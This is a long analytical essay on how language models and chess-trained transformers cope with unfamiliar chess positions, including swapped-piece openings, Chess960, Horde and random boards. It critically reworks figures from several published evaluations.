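GPT-4 did far worse after the swap under either explanation, and the choice between them mainly affects what we conclude went wrong. If it mostly answered "no" because it was still using the ordinary starting position, its perfect score on the comprehension check is weaker evidence that it applied the swap when judging openings. The check was a separate prompt, so a model may well name c1 and f1 when asked where the knights start, then go back to g1 when deciding whether a knight can reach g3.

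### Difficulty, prompting and time to reason

The two versions of the chess task are fairly closely matched, which partly answers the objection that the swapped one is harder. White has 20 legal first moves from either starting position, 16 with pawns and 4 with knights, and all the openings are four plies long. Wu and colleagues tried to make the two versions of each of their tasks equally difficult, but concede that this isn't always possible and that there may be no objective measure of difficulty.

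The swap also gives the model something extra to remember. The researchers discuss a similar problem in a melody task, where a model had to name a note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. The researchers reply that a model that needs the extra step may rely too heavily on the usual key. The same could apply to a model that starts from the ordinary board and then exchanges the knights and bishops. That seems right but incomplete, because an extra step is also another chance to make a mistake, even for a model that understands both boards perfectly well. Such mistakes could account for some of GPT-4's drop in performance.

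The test could also have been too easy, since the swapped start is one of the Chess960 arrangements and may have appeared in the training data. Wu and colleagues point out that the gaps they measured might be larger under conditions a model had never seen. For chess, the gap could hardly have been larger, because GPT-4 was already close to chance with the swapped start.

A more serious worry is that a better prompt might close the gap, which the researchers accept nobody can rule out. They think it unlikely because the gap appeared in all their tasks under different prompts, and because worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic without removing it. But the arithmetic results support this view less than the researchers suggest. With 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. In base 8, it rose from 60.2% to 97.3% with one example and to 99.9% with 16, the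 same as in base 10. The researchers did not try worked examples in chess.

The prompt could also have given the new starting position as FEN, which begins `rbnqknbr/pppppppp`, so that the model did not have to work it out from a description. In *ChessArena*, o3 and other reasoning models gave fewer legal moves when they had to rebuild the board themselves. The description was also garbled ("the knights are at placed that where bishops used to be"), but GPT-4 coped with the same wording in the comprehension check, so the grammar is probably not the problem.

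Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they expect that people could manage unfamiliar conditions with enough time to think and correct themselves, though they might also do worse if they had to answer quickly. That expectation is reasonable for a task this short, since anyone who knows how a knight moves can set up the swapped board and try the four moves. The researchers acknowledge that it is debatable whether the models had a comparable opportunity. GPT-4 had only an instruction to think step by step, and it predates models trained to reason at length and check their own work.

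### Later models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this task on models from 2025 or 2026. Those models would probably do much better. GPT-4 misjudged the legality of about one in eight ordinary openings, whereas the leading models of late 2026 find a legal move at the first attempt in at least 98% of the positions in their games. But those are ordinary games in which the models are shown the board. GPT-4 also did well from the ordinary starting position, so these results don't show how well newer models would do with the knights and bishops swapped.

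The closest thing to a rerun is a puzzle in Gelman's *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026), a blog post that quotes the economist Gary Smith. Abhijit Mahabal had described a variant to o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, in which knights and bishops swap both their starting squares and their moves. This is ordinary chess with two names switched, since the piece on b1 still moves like a knight but is called a bishop. o1 did not recognize this and predicted new tactics and pitfalls. Mahabal then swapped the pieces' shapes as well, which restores the ordinary game completely, and o1 produced 1,406 words of advice on how to play it.

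In the comments, one reader reported that "5.2-thinking" spotted the trick immediately. Another found that Gemini 3 failed in its fast mode and corrected itself in its thinking mode, but warned that the puzzle was already online, where a model could have found the answer. These are single attempts by blog readers. The puzzle also tests a different skill, because it requires a model to notice that nothing has changed, while the legality task requires it to follow the consequences of a change. Another commenter observed that chatbots are reluctant to tell users that a question makes no sense, which may partly explain why o1 played along.

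*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) provides some firmer evidence that the familiar setup can mislead newer models. In one experiment, five models looked at pictures of starting positions from chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) in which one piece was missing or replaced by another of the same colour, and had to count all the pieces or those of one kind, such as the knights. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, all scored above 26%, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 10%. The mistakes could come from reporting the usual number of pieces without looking closely, or from seeing the board poorly. All five models did better on chess than on xiangqi, so familiarity with a game may help a model notice a change as well as lead it to overlook one.

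## Full games of Chess960 and Horde

A player in a full game has to find a legal and reasonably good move dozens of times in a row, which is much harder than judging whether a four-ply opening is legal. The controlled results for full games with changed starting positions come from chess-trained transformers. Nobody appears to have published a comparable set of Chess960 games by general-purpose models. Pleiss and colleagues gave such models boards with randomly placed pieces but asked for single moves, so it is unknown how well GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 would play Chess960.

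One advantage of using chess-trained transformers for this kind of test is that researchers know exactly what is in the training data. If it contains only ordinary games, a Chess960 start is new to the network. The drawback is that researchers cannot tell the network that the starting position or rules have changed.

### Early results in Chess960

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict Stockfish's score for every legal move in positions from 10 million Lichess games. To choose a move, a program uses the network to score each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted score, without searching later moves. It can't play an illegal move because it chooses only from legal ones.

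The smallest network had 9 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It reached a Lichess rating of 2054 in blitz, a fast form of ordinary chess, where it played almost entirely against other programs. Its Chess960 rating was only 1539. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the new positions were too different from the training data for their models to handle.

On a single rating scale, a player rated 515 points higher would score about 0.95 points per game. But Lichess rates Chess960 separately, against different opponents, so the 515-point difference combines a real decline in play with any difference between the two groups of opponents.

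A later tournament allows a better comparison. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) entered the earlier study's largest network, which has 270 million parameters, alongside their own model, MAV. Both played ordinary chess and Chess960 against several levels of Stockfish. MAV's training data included 1.2 billion Chess960 positions as well as 3.1 billion from ordinary chess, so its Chess960 results show how a network performs when the variant is familiar, not how it handles unfamiliar positions.

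| Player | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAV | 1367 | 1278 | −89 |
| 270-million-parameter network | 1370 | 1208 | −162 |
| Stockfish, level 15 | 1520 | 1436 | −84 |
| Stockfish, level 10 | 1225 | 1141 | −84 |

As in *Game Arena*, each column has its own zero point, so only changes relative to other players are meaningful. The two Stockfish levels closest in strength to the networks both dropped by 84 points. Relative to them, MAV lost 5 points and the older network lost 78. Relative to levels 5 and 17, MAV lost 50 to 54 points and the older network lost 123 to 127. Whichever level is used, the older network lost 73 points more than MAV. Schultz and colleagues suggest that MAV's training on Chess960 may explain the difference. This seems likely because the two networks were equally strong in ordinary chess, but MAV is also ten times as large.

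A strong network with no Chess960 training lost roughly 80 to 130 points in this tournament, far fewer than the 515 points the smaller network lost on Lichess. Network size may explain some of the difference, but the separate Lichess ratings probably explain a good deal of it too.

MAV also played in the tournament with a tree search like Leela Chess Zero's. With 2,000 steps of search per move, it gained 340 points in ordinary chess and 324 in Chess960. Search evidently helps about as much from shuffled starting positions as from the usual one, at least for a network trained on both games.

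### Legal moves in positions missing from the training data

*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) is the most detailed study of a network trained only on ordinary chess. It concludes that the network follows the rules reliably but has more trouble with strategy. Two conference versions from 2026, *Out-of-Distribution Study of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* and *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, reach the same overall conclusion. The figures below are from the October 2025 version.

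The researchers used the same type of 270-million-parameter network and the same Lichess positions as Ruoss and colleagues, but trained it differently, to copy Stockfish's best move. The network reads a FEN string and gives a probability to each of 1,968 conceivable moves. Its answer is the most probable move, even if that move is illegal, so its legal-move rate measures how well it follows the rules.

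Before training, the researchers removed every position with more pieces of one kind than a side starts with, such as three white queens, and every position where a side had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can arise when a pawn reaches the last rank and becomes another piece. The filter removed only 0.43% of about 528 million positions, but it guaranteed that the network had never seen one. The researchers then tested it on these sets of positions, checking whether its move was legal and whether it was among Stockfish's best one, three or ten:

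| Positions | Legal | Best move | Top three | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
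| Chess960 starts | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starts | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 84.6% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

The network had almost no trouble with the puzzles of the removed kinds. It made four illegal moves in 1,000 puzzles, all involving pinned pieces. Pinned pieces appeared in 342 of the puzzles, so it made this kind of mistake in only about 1% of them. In one, it moved a black queen from d5 to g2 for what looked like checkmate, but leaving d5 exposed Black's own king to the white queen on b3. The move fit a familiar winning pattern but was illegal because of the pin.

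Move quality fell much further in game positions of the kinds that had been removed. A puzzle has only one good move, as Mészáros and colleagues point out, whereas an ordinary position may have several. A player with three queens can often win in many ways, so a move other than Stockfish's top move may do no harm. The average centipawn or Win% loss would show how much of the decline matters.

The knights-and-rooks boards are the most extreme. Each has the two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights. The network still gave a legal move nine times out of ten. But a rough count suggests that White has 60 or 70 legal moves on a typical board, so a random legal move would be in the top ten around 15% of the time, about as often as the network's was. On these boards, the network seems to have kept most of its grasp of the rules but almost none of its ability to choose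 good moves.

#### The first move in Chess960

At first sight, a legal-move rate of 96.5% from 959 unfamiliar starting positions is strong evidence that the network knows the rules. But every pawn can move one or two squares forward from any of these starts. A network that always played `d4` and ignored the back rank completely would have scored 100%. Its actual first moves look uncomfortably close to that:

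| First move | Network | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| d4 | 360 | 150 |
| c4 | 335 | 117 |
| e4 | 70 | 148 |
| f4 | 44 | 124 |
| Other pawn moves | 42 | 394 |
| Knight moves | 74 | 26 |
| Illegal moves | 34 | 0 |

The network played `d4` or `c4` in 72% of the positions, compared with 28% for Stockfish. Subtracting its other moves from the total leaves 34 illegal moves, which exactly matches the reported legal-move rate. Pins can't explain them, because no piece can be pinned before the pawns have moved. Mészáros and colleagues don't list the illegal moves, but most were probably attempts to move a piece on the back rank, since pawn moves are so hard to get wrong here. If all of them were, about a third of the network's 108 attempts to move such a piece were illegal. For example, it might have tried to move a bishop from g1 as if it were the usual knight.

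The network had a strong bias towards two moves, but it was evidently using some information about the back rank. It matched Stockfish's first choice in 22.7% of the positions, compared with 15.6% for a player that always chose `d4`. If it had played each move just as often but without regard to the arrangement, it would have matched about 12% of the time.

That bias more likely reflects a general tendency, learned from many different early positions in which moving the c- or d-pawn was good, than a memorised first move. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions from the training data, so the usual starting position appears once, not 10 million times. Mészáros and colleagues went through their data just under five times, so the network was trained on that position about five times.

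### Playing strength against the same engines

Mészáros and colleagues held separate tournaments in ordinary chess and Chess960. The network and five weakened versions of Stockfish (levels 0 to 4) played 100 games per pairing. In ordinary chess, the games began from lines in the *Encyclopaedia of Chess Openings*. In Chess960, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side.

The network's moves were legal 99.92% of the time in ordinary chess and 99.36% of the time in Chess960, so illegal moves were eight times as common in Chess960. The researchers think the few errors in ordinary chess may come from pawn promotions, which led to positions of the removed kinds in 0.29% of the network's turns.

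The ratings in each tournament average zero:

| Player | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, level 4 | 205 | 240 |
| Stockfish, level 3 | 114 | 169 |
| Stockfish, level 2 | −27 | 14 |
| Stockfish, level 1 | −126 | −86 |
| Stockfish, level 0 | −253 | −227 |
| Network | 88 | −110 |

The network fell from third place to fifth, and its rating dropped by 198 points. That understates its loss, because the network's own rating is part of the average that the scale sets to zero. When the network gets weaker, all the Stockfish ratings go up a little. Comparing it with the average of the five engines avoids this:

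ordinary chess: 88 − (−17.4) = 105.4

Chess960: −110 − 22.0 = −132.0

loss: 105.4 + 132.0 ≈ 237

The network therefore lost about 240 points relative to the same engines, and its score against them fell from 61% to 36%. Each of its ratings is uncertain by about 26 points, so chance can't explain a loss this large. The calculation assumes that each Stockfish level is equally strong in both games, which may not be true. However, the gap between levels 0 and 4 hardly changed (458 points in ordinary chess and 467 in Chess960), so shuffling the pieces at least didn't change the levels' order or spacing.

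#### How much of the loss comes from the opening

Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in these games, so the network's tendency to open with `d4` or `c4` could not have contributed to this loss. The network took over in a position reached by sensible moves, and whatever made it play worse must have acted after move ten.

Opening knowledge could still have helped in the ordinary games. A line from the encyclopaedia may lead to a position that the network has seen, or a very similar one, and similar positions may follow for several moves. This is far less likely in Chess960. But in both games, play soon moves beyond the exact positions seen in training. Ruoss and colleagues found only 14.7% of their test positions in the training data, mostly from very early in the game. For MAV, 10% of the positions it played were in the training data, and almost none of those between moves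 20 and 50 were. A mistake at move 12 can still lose a game, so the few familiar moves may matter more than their number suggests.

The tournament by Schultz and colleagues also suggests that missing opening knowledge does not explain most of the 240-point loss. Its Chess960 games began from the shuffled starting position, so the older network had to play the whole opening on its own, yet it lost only about 80 to 130 points. If missing opening knowledge were the main problem, it would probably have lost more than a network that skipped the first ten moves. The comparison is loose because the two networks were trained differently and the two tournaments use different rating scales.

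Illegal moves are another possible explanation. The older network chose from a list of legal moves, and the newer one did not. Mészáros and colleagues don't specify what happened after an illegal move. If it lost the game immediately, the network made 40 moves per game, and errors were independent, the newer network would have forfeited about 3% of its ordinary games and 23% of its Chess960 games. Without those games, its scores would be roughly 63% and 47%, a fall of about 16 percentage points instead of 25. If the program instead replaced an illegal move with a legal one, the effect would be much smaller. We would need the number of forfeits to tell how much illegal moves contributed to the fall.

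The rest is probably a loss of broader pattern recall. After ten moves, a Chess960 position may still have a rook shut in behind a bishop or a king on an unusual square, and the network has to evaluate it based on training with other kinds of positions. Castling could add to the difficulty, because the training data had no positions that combined castling rights with a king anywhere but e1 or e8.

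A better-matched experiment would let Stockfish play the first ten moves in ordinary chess too, so that both games start from comparable points. It would also include Chess960 games from the first move, to show how much the opening itself lowers performance.

### Nearly equal ratings on Lichess

The same network seemed to play Chess960 as well as ordinary chess against opponents on Lichess. Its rating was 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in bullet, the fastest common form of ordinary chess.

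| | Ordinary chess (bullet) | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1550 ± 45 | 1571 ± 51 | 1178 ± 68 |
| Share of players rated lower | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |
| Games | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Games against humans | 14% | 57% | 76% |
| Average opponent's rating | 1572 | 2041 | 1650 |
| Wins / draws / losses | 24 / 41 / 35% | 23 / 14 / 63% | 14 / 32 / 54% |

As with the 9-million-parameter network, the ratings come from separate pools. A player rated 1571 in Chess960 ranks above a smaller share of the people and programs in that pool than a player rated 1550 does in bullet, so the network did slightly worse in Chess960. The tournament suggested a much larger difference.

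Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents explain the rest of the difference between the tournament and Lichess results. People rely on patterns and memorised openings, while Stockfish searches for a good move in the same way whatever the starting position. If shuffling the pieces weakens the network and its human opponents about equally, its Lichess rating will barely change, but it will do worse against the tournament's engines, which shuffling weakens little. This explanation is plausible and would make the two results compatible.

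But the opponents also changed. Only 14% of the bullet games were against humans, compared with 57% of the Chess960 games. That difference alone could hide a decline. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2895 at blitz when it played only humans and 2299 when it played mostly programs, under the same rules. They suggest three possible reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost positions that the network might fail to win, the ratings of humans and programs may not be on the same scale because the two groups rarely meet, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

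Draws may also have lowered the bullet rating. The network receives only the current board as input, so it can't detect when a move will repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. It drew 41% of its bullet games and 14% of its Chess960 games. If it drew many bullet games it should have won, its bullet rating understates its strength in ordinary positions, and the gap between bullet and Chess960 looks smaller than it is.

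The Chess960 rating is also hard to interpret because a player who scores 30% against opponents averaging 2041 would normally have a rating near 1890, not 1571. The score and the rating can both be right if the opponents varied widely in strength, for instance if the network lost nearly every game to very strong programs and scored about evenly against ordinary players. In that case their average rating is not very informative, and 100 games is a small sample for judging whether this happened. The tournament is better evidence of whether the network itself plays worse, because the opponents and the number of games were the same in both variants. The Lichess result is mainly a reminder that a rating can stay level while play gets worse.

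### Horde

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces. White still wins by checkmate, but Black has to capture everything White has. The network had no information about Black's new objective, so it could only play as if the game were ordinary chess.

In Horde, the network gave a legal move 95.96% of the time, or 94.74% as White and 97.18% as Black. White has no king, so none of White's illegal moves can come from moving a pinned piece. The network must have made more basic mistakes, perhaps because ordinary chess never has pawns on White's first rank or so many pawns blocking each other. If errors were independent, the network would get through 40 moves without an illegal one in about a fifth of its games.

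In a tournament against five levels of Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that supports chess variants, the network came last with a score of 15% and a rating of −350. The weakest engine was rated −223. Mészáros and colleagues report 31 wins in 250 games as White and 76 in 250 as Black, but their results table gives 45 wins as Black. The 76 appears to be the total for both colours, a total that fits the overall score.

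The researchers find it surprising that the network did better as Black, which has a new objective, than as White, which still has to give checkmate. With the corrected count, the figures are 18% as Black and 12% as White. This gap may have nothing to do with adapting to the objective, because Black was the easier side in this tournament and won 61% of the games that the engines played against each other.

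Mészáros and colleagues also describe the network as learning that captures are good for Black. It had no Horde training from which to learn this, but taking undefended pieces is good in ordinary chess too, and it also suits Black's objective in Horde. The network's wins as Black could therefore have come from recalling ordinary chess patterns, without working out that objective.

### Training data and legal moves

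The networks in these tests had learned from hundreds of millions of positions. With much less data, a chess-trained transformer may not even follow the rules in ordinary chess. Tang trained three versions of a 25-million-parameter model, KinGPT, on pairs of a position and its best move, and tested them on 600 positions from checkmate puzzles:

| Version | Training positions | Characters processed | Legal moves | Best moves |
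|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker | 13,341,057 from puzzles | 500 billion | 98.5% | 81.7% |
| Beaver | 54,681 from Stockfish games | 25 billion | 28.3% | 2.2% |
| Chimera | 13,395,738 from both | 500 billion | 99.5% | 84.6% |

The models are the same size, so their training must explain the gap between 98.5% and 28.3%. Tang attributes it mainly to the kind of positions in the data. Woodpecker was trained on puzzles like those in the test (though not the same ones), while Beaver was trained only on positions from 1,050 games between versions of Stockfish.

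However, the amount of data also differed. Woodpecker had 244 times as many distinct positions but only 20 times as much training text. Beaver was therefore trained on each of its positions about 12 times as often, which gave it more opportunity to memorise them and less pressure to learn general rules. Chimera's results can't separate the two explanations because nearly all of its data came from Woodpecker's puzzles.

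Results from other networks suggest that the amount and variety of data matter more than Tang's explanation implies. Mészáros and colleagues trained their network only on game positions, and it gave a legal move in all 1,000 of the ordinary puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to copy Stockfish's best moves in game positions, and its moves were legal in 99.6% of puzzle positions. Enough game positions can evidently teach a network the rules well enough for puzzles. Training one KinGPT on 54,681 puzzle positions and another on the same number of game positions, for equally long, would show how much the type of position matters on its own.

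## Randomly placed pieces under the ordinary rules

Mészáros and colleagues found that a chess-trained transformer mostly keeps to the rules on very strange boards, such as their positions full of knights and rooks. General-purpose models do much worse when they answer with little or no reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues gave five of them boards with randomly placed pieces, and the models broke the rules in 52% to 96% of their answers. When GPT-5 was allowed more reasoning, its share of illegal moves on these boards fell from 65% to 12%. The researchers conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised, but their figures fit a more favourable reading at least as well.

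### Three sets of 500 positions

The test compares three sets of positions, chosen to be less and less like anything in the models' training data.

The common positions come from well-known openings. A program searched outward from the standard starting position and kept positions that occur in at least 1,000 games in the Lichess Masters database. A threshold of 100 games let in too many little-studied positions, and one of 10,000 left too few.

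To produce unrecorded positions, the program made ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position already in the database. Most of the pieces remain on the board, so many habits from ordinary openings still help.

For the random boards, the program placed ten pieces per side on random squares, and a later piece could replace an earlier one. It used fewer pawns than usual, because much of what players recognise in a position is its pawn structure. Each side had to have exactly one king, no pawn could stand on an impossible square, and the side not to move could not be in check. The side to move was in check in more than half of the positions.

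| | Common | Unrecorded | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves, mean ± standard deviation | 26.3 ± 4.4 | 31.2 ± 7.7 | 19.8 ± 18.9 |
| White's material, in pawns | 39.0 ± 0.1 | 37.8 ± 2.2 | 24.4 ± 4.7 |
| Black's material, in pawns | 39.0 ± 0.1 | 37.8 ± 2.3 | 25.0 ± 4.7 |
| Side to move in check | 0.4% | 3.4% | 54.0% |

The random boards are also lopsided. If White's and Black's material vary independently, one side typically starts ahead by material worth about five pawns, or one rook.

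Every model got the same prompt with a FEN string. The answer had to be in JSON, with the move in coordinate notation first, then in standard notation, followed by a justification of at most three sentences. The prompt forbade outside tools and warned that an illegal move would count as a failed attempt. Because the move comes before the justification, a model that doesn't reason before answering has to choose its move without having written anything about the position.

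Stockfish 17.1 scored the moves at a search depth of 30. Pleiss and colleagues also tested two reference players: one that picked legal moves at random, and Leela Chess Zero with two seconds per position. Leela lost an average of 25.1 centipawns per move, with averages for individual sets ranging from 3.9 to 53.7.

The researchers collected the GPT answers between August and October 2025 and the Claude and Gemini answers in March 2026. All of these models have successors, so the results are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

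### Illegal moves and the problem of check

Every model made illegal moves more often as the positions became less familiar. The table shows the share of illegal moves at the lowest reasoning setting, with coordinate notation for the GPT models and standard notation for the other two.

| Model | Common | Unrecorded | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
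| GPT-5 | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

An earlier version of the paper swaps the Gemini and Claude results. The results as given here fit other tests better, since *Game Arena* rated Gemini 3 Flash Preview more than 1,000 points above Claude Opus 4.5. Both models show the same pattern, so swapping them would change little.

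GPT-5 does far better than GPT-4o on common positions, where the newer models almost never break the rules. On random boards, the two differ by only 2.6 percentage points, which is less than the difference's standard error of about 3 points.

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence that the models fail to generalise. Because the rules are the same in every position, they argue, a player who has learned them should become slower on an unfamiliar board but not less accurate. They also argue that it is no harder to tell whether a move is legal on the random boards, but the number of checks on those boards makes this doubtful.

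A player in check may only capture the attacker, block its line of attack or move the king. If a random board with a check allows about four legal moves, the boards without a check must allow about 38 for the overall average to be 19.8. A player who knew exactly how each piece moves but ignored check would then find a legal move only about one time in ten on the boards with a check. That player's illegal-move rate would be close to 50% on random boards and almost zero on common positions. The figure of four is a guess, but the large spread in the number of legal moves suggests that the boards fall into two very different groups.

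The models broke the rules much more often when they were in check. On random boards with a check, the illegal-move rate ranged from 21.9% for GPT-5 at moderate effort to 99.3% for GPT-3.5. Without a check, the range was 0.9% to 87.8%. Boards with a check accounted for 97% of GPT-5's illegal moves at moderate effort. For GPT-3.5 the figure was 57%, hardly more than those boards' share of the total, because it also failed often without a check.

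Check explains only part of the increase in illegal moves. If we leave out all positions with a check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate still rises from 32.7% on unrecorded positions to 51.7% on random boards, as does every other model's rate. At low effort, then, unfamiliar boards seem to make the models worse at tracking where the pieces are or how they move, as well as whether the king is under attack.

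GPT-5 at moderate effort, by contrast, made about two illegal moves on the 230 random boards where the king was not in check and about 59 on the 270 where it was. It can evidently read a random FEN string and move the pieces correctly, but it has trouble with some checks. It answered all 17 checks in the unrecorded positions legally, which would have only about a 1.5% chance of happening at its failure rate on random boards with a check. The checks on random boards are probably harder, because an attacker may be on the far side of the board, or two pieces may attack the king at once, in which case only a king move is legal.

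### The quality of the legal moves

The penalty for illegal moves accounts for most of the average losses, so the next comparison leaves those moves out. The figures below for Gemini and Claude come from subtracting the penalties from their published averages.

| Model, lowest reasoning setting | Common | Unrecorded | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54 | 394 | 749 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 325 | 535 |
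| GPT-5 | 26 | 292 | 537 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 136 | 439 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 318 | 392 |

On common positions, Gemini's and Claude's legal moves are almost equally good, and nearly as good as the engine's. On unrecorded positions, Claude's legal moves fall short of the engine's by more than twice as much as Gemini's. A test that used only well-known openings would have missed this difference. On random boards, Claude's average looks slightly better than Gemini's, but it covers only the 28% of boards on which Claude found a legal move.

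A mistake may do more damage in one set of positions than in another, so Pleiss and colleagues divided each model's loss on legal moves by the loss of the player that moves at random. On common positions, GPT-5 at minimal effort lost about a quarter as much as the random player. On random boards, no GPT model without extended reasoning did better than the random player, and the researchers infer that these models have no strategic ability there.

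That inference is too strong, because the two averages cover different boards. The random player's average includes every random board, even those with a check and only one or two legal moves. With two legal moves, a random player finds the best one half the time, so such boards probably lower its average loss. The models tend to answer illegally on these same boards, and a model's average excludes any board it answered illegally. The comparison therefore probably makes the models look worse relative to the random player. It would be fairer to average the random player's loss over only those boards on which the model gave a legal move. GPT-4o and GPT-5 at minimal effort might then come out somewhat ahead of random play, though a loss of 537 centipawns per move is terrible either way.

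#### Is progress slowing?

Pleiss and colleagues also compared successive GPT models, this time including illegal moves. Each percentage is the reduction in average loss from one model to the next.

| | Common | Unrecorded | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 70.7% | 35.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 (minimal effort) | 69.9% | 10.8% | 5.7% |

They read this as a sign that larger models trained the same way are unlikely to close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions. Two steps are little evidence of a trend. Gemini 3 Flash, released four months after GPT-5, lost about 14% less than GPT-5 on random boards at a similarly low setting, a bigger gain than either step in the GPT series.

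The comparison also leaves out GPT-5's main difference from GPT-4o, its ability to reason at length before answering. With moderate reasoning effort, GPT-5's loss on random boards is about two thirds lower than GPT-4o's. The finding of a slowdown therefore covers only models that answer almost immediately. It may well be right for them, since when GPT-5 answered that way, its legal moves on random boards were no better than GPT-4o's.

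### What more reasoning does for GPT-5

GPT-5 at moderate effort gave a legal move in every common and every unrecorded position. On random boards, its legal-move rate rose from 35.0% to 87.6%. Before answering, it wrote an average of 3,426 tokens on common positions, 11,800 on unrecorded ones and 16,953 on random boards, which the researchers convert to about 10, 35 and 51 pages of text per move.

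With illegal moves counted at 1,000, moderate effort brought the average loss down to 11.72 centipawns on common positions and 298.81 on random boards. These are reductions of 77.25% and 64.69%, so the losses at minimal effort must have been

common positions: 11.72 / (1 − 0.7725) ≈ 51.5

random boards: 298.81 / (1 − 0.6469) ≈ 846.3

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions can now be measured in two ways, and they point in opposite directions.

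| Average loss, illegal moves included | Minimal effort | Moderate effort |
|---|---|---|
| Common positions | 51.5 | 11.7 |
| Random boards | 846.3 | 298.8 |
| Random divided by common | 16.4 | 25.5 |
| Random minus common | 794.7 | 287.1 |

Pleiss and colleagues rely mainly on the ratio, which rises from about 16 on random boards to about 25 on common positions, so reasoning helps proportionally more on common positions. From this and the lower relative gain per token, they conclude that written reasoning mostly helps a model find the right memory and is much less help in working out something new. The difference shrinks by almost two thirds, which suggests the reverse. In centipawns, reasoning saved 547 per move on random boards and only 40 on common positions.

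Small losses on common positions distort both measures. GPT-5 was losing 51.5 centipawns per move on those positions and could not improve by more than that, so the difference was almost bound to shrink once it improved a lot on random boards. The ratio can rise easily because it divides by a number close to zero. It would not have changed if GPT-5 had lost 18.2 centipawns on common positions instead of 11.7, and that gap of 6.5 centipawns is trivial in chess. Sampling error makes the 11.7 uncertain by about plus or minus 4, which would put the ratio at moderate effort between about 19 and 40.

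Leela Chess Zero's highest average loss is about 14 times its lowest. The highest probably comes from the random boards and the lowest from the common positions, in which case its ratio is not far from GPT-5's at minimal effort. Yet Leela searches and plays well on both sets. A player that searches well can therefore have a high ratio, so the ratio alone is weak evidence of how a player chooses its moves.

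Leaving out illegal moves helps show where the higher ratio comes from. These figures are from the researchers' check on coordinate notation, in which Stockfish searched to a depth of only 20.

| Average loss, legal moves only | Minimal effort | Moderate effort | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common positions | 26.32 | 9.29 | 64.7% |
| Unrecorded positions | 292.10 | 69.54 | 76.2% |
| Random boards | 537.23 | 185.84 | 65.4% |
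| Random divided by common | 20.4 | 20.0 | |
| Random minus common | 510.9 | 176.6 | |

Reasoning improved GPT-5's legal moves by almost exactly the same proportion on the most familiar and the least familiar positions. If anything, this understates the gain on random boards, because the average at moderate effort includes many, probably harder, boards on which GPT-5 had previously failed to find any legal move.

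The growing ratio therefore comes from the illegal moves. With reasoning, GPT-5 made none on common positions, but 12.4% of its moves on random boards were still illegal. Each illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, and these account for 124 of the 287 centipawns that GPT-5 lost per move in this version of the test. Nearly all of them were on boards with a check. So the evidence that reasoning "amplifies" memory largely reflects GPT-5's trouble with checks on random boards, which is a real weakness but a much narrower one than the paper's conclusion suggests.

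The results on unrecorded positions also fit poorly with the paper's interpretation. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss most on these positions, by 85.3% with illegal moves included. If it mainly helped GPT-5 retrieve positions it had seen before, the reduction should have been largest on the common ones. Since the database contains none of the unrecorded positions, GPT-5 is unlikely to have remembered the right move. It could still have recalled broader patterns, such as typical ways to win an undefended piece, and reasoning might have helped it apply them.

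#### Gains per token

The researchers also argue that reasoning becomes less efficient on unfamiliar positions. They found that loss fell by 22.55% per 1,000 tokens on common positions, 7.23% on unrecorded ones and 3.81% on random boards.

Long answers are automatically at a disadvantage on this measure, because no answer can reduce the loss by more than 100%. To match the rate for common positions, GPT-5's 16,953 tokens on random boards would have had to reduce its loss by 382%. In centipawns, however, GPT-5 saved more per 1,000 tokens on random boards (about 32) than on common positions (about 12). Testing several levels of effort within each set to see where the loss stops falling would be more informative. With only two levels, we can't tell whether GPT-5 had reached its limit on random boards or would have kept improving.

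The higher token count is roughly what one would expect if GPT-5 calculates more when it can rely less on memory. It could equally result from repeatedly losing track of the board and starting again. But GPT-5 was given the position, unlike the reasoning models in *ChessArena*'s blindfold condition. Its moves on random boards without a check were also nearly always legal, which suggests that it kept track most of the time.

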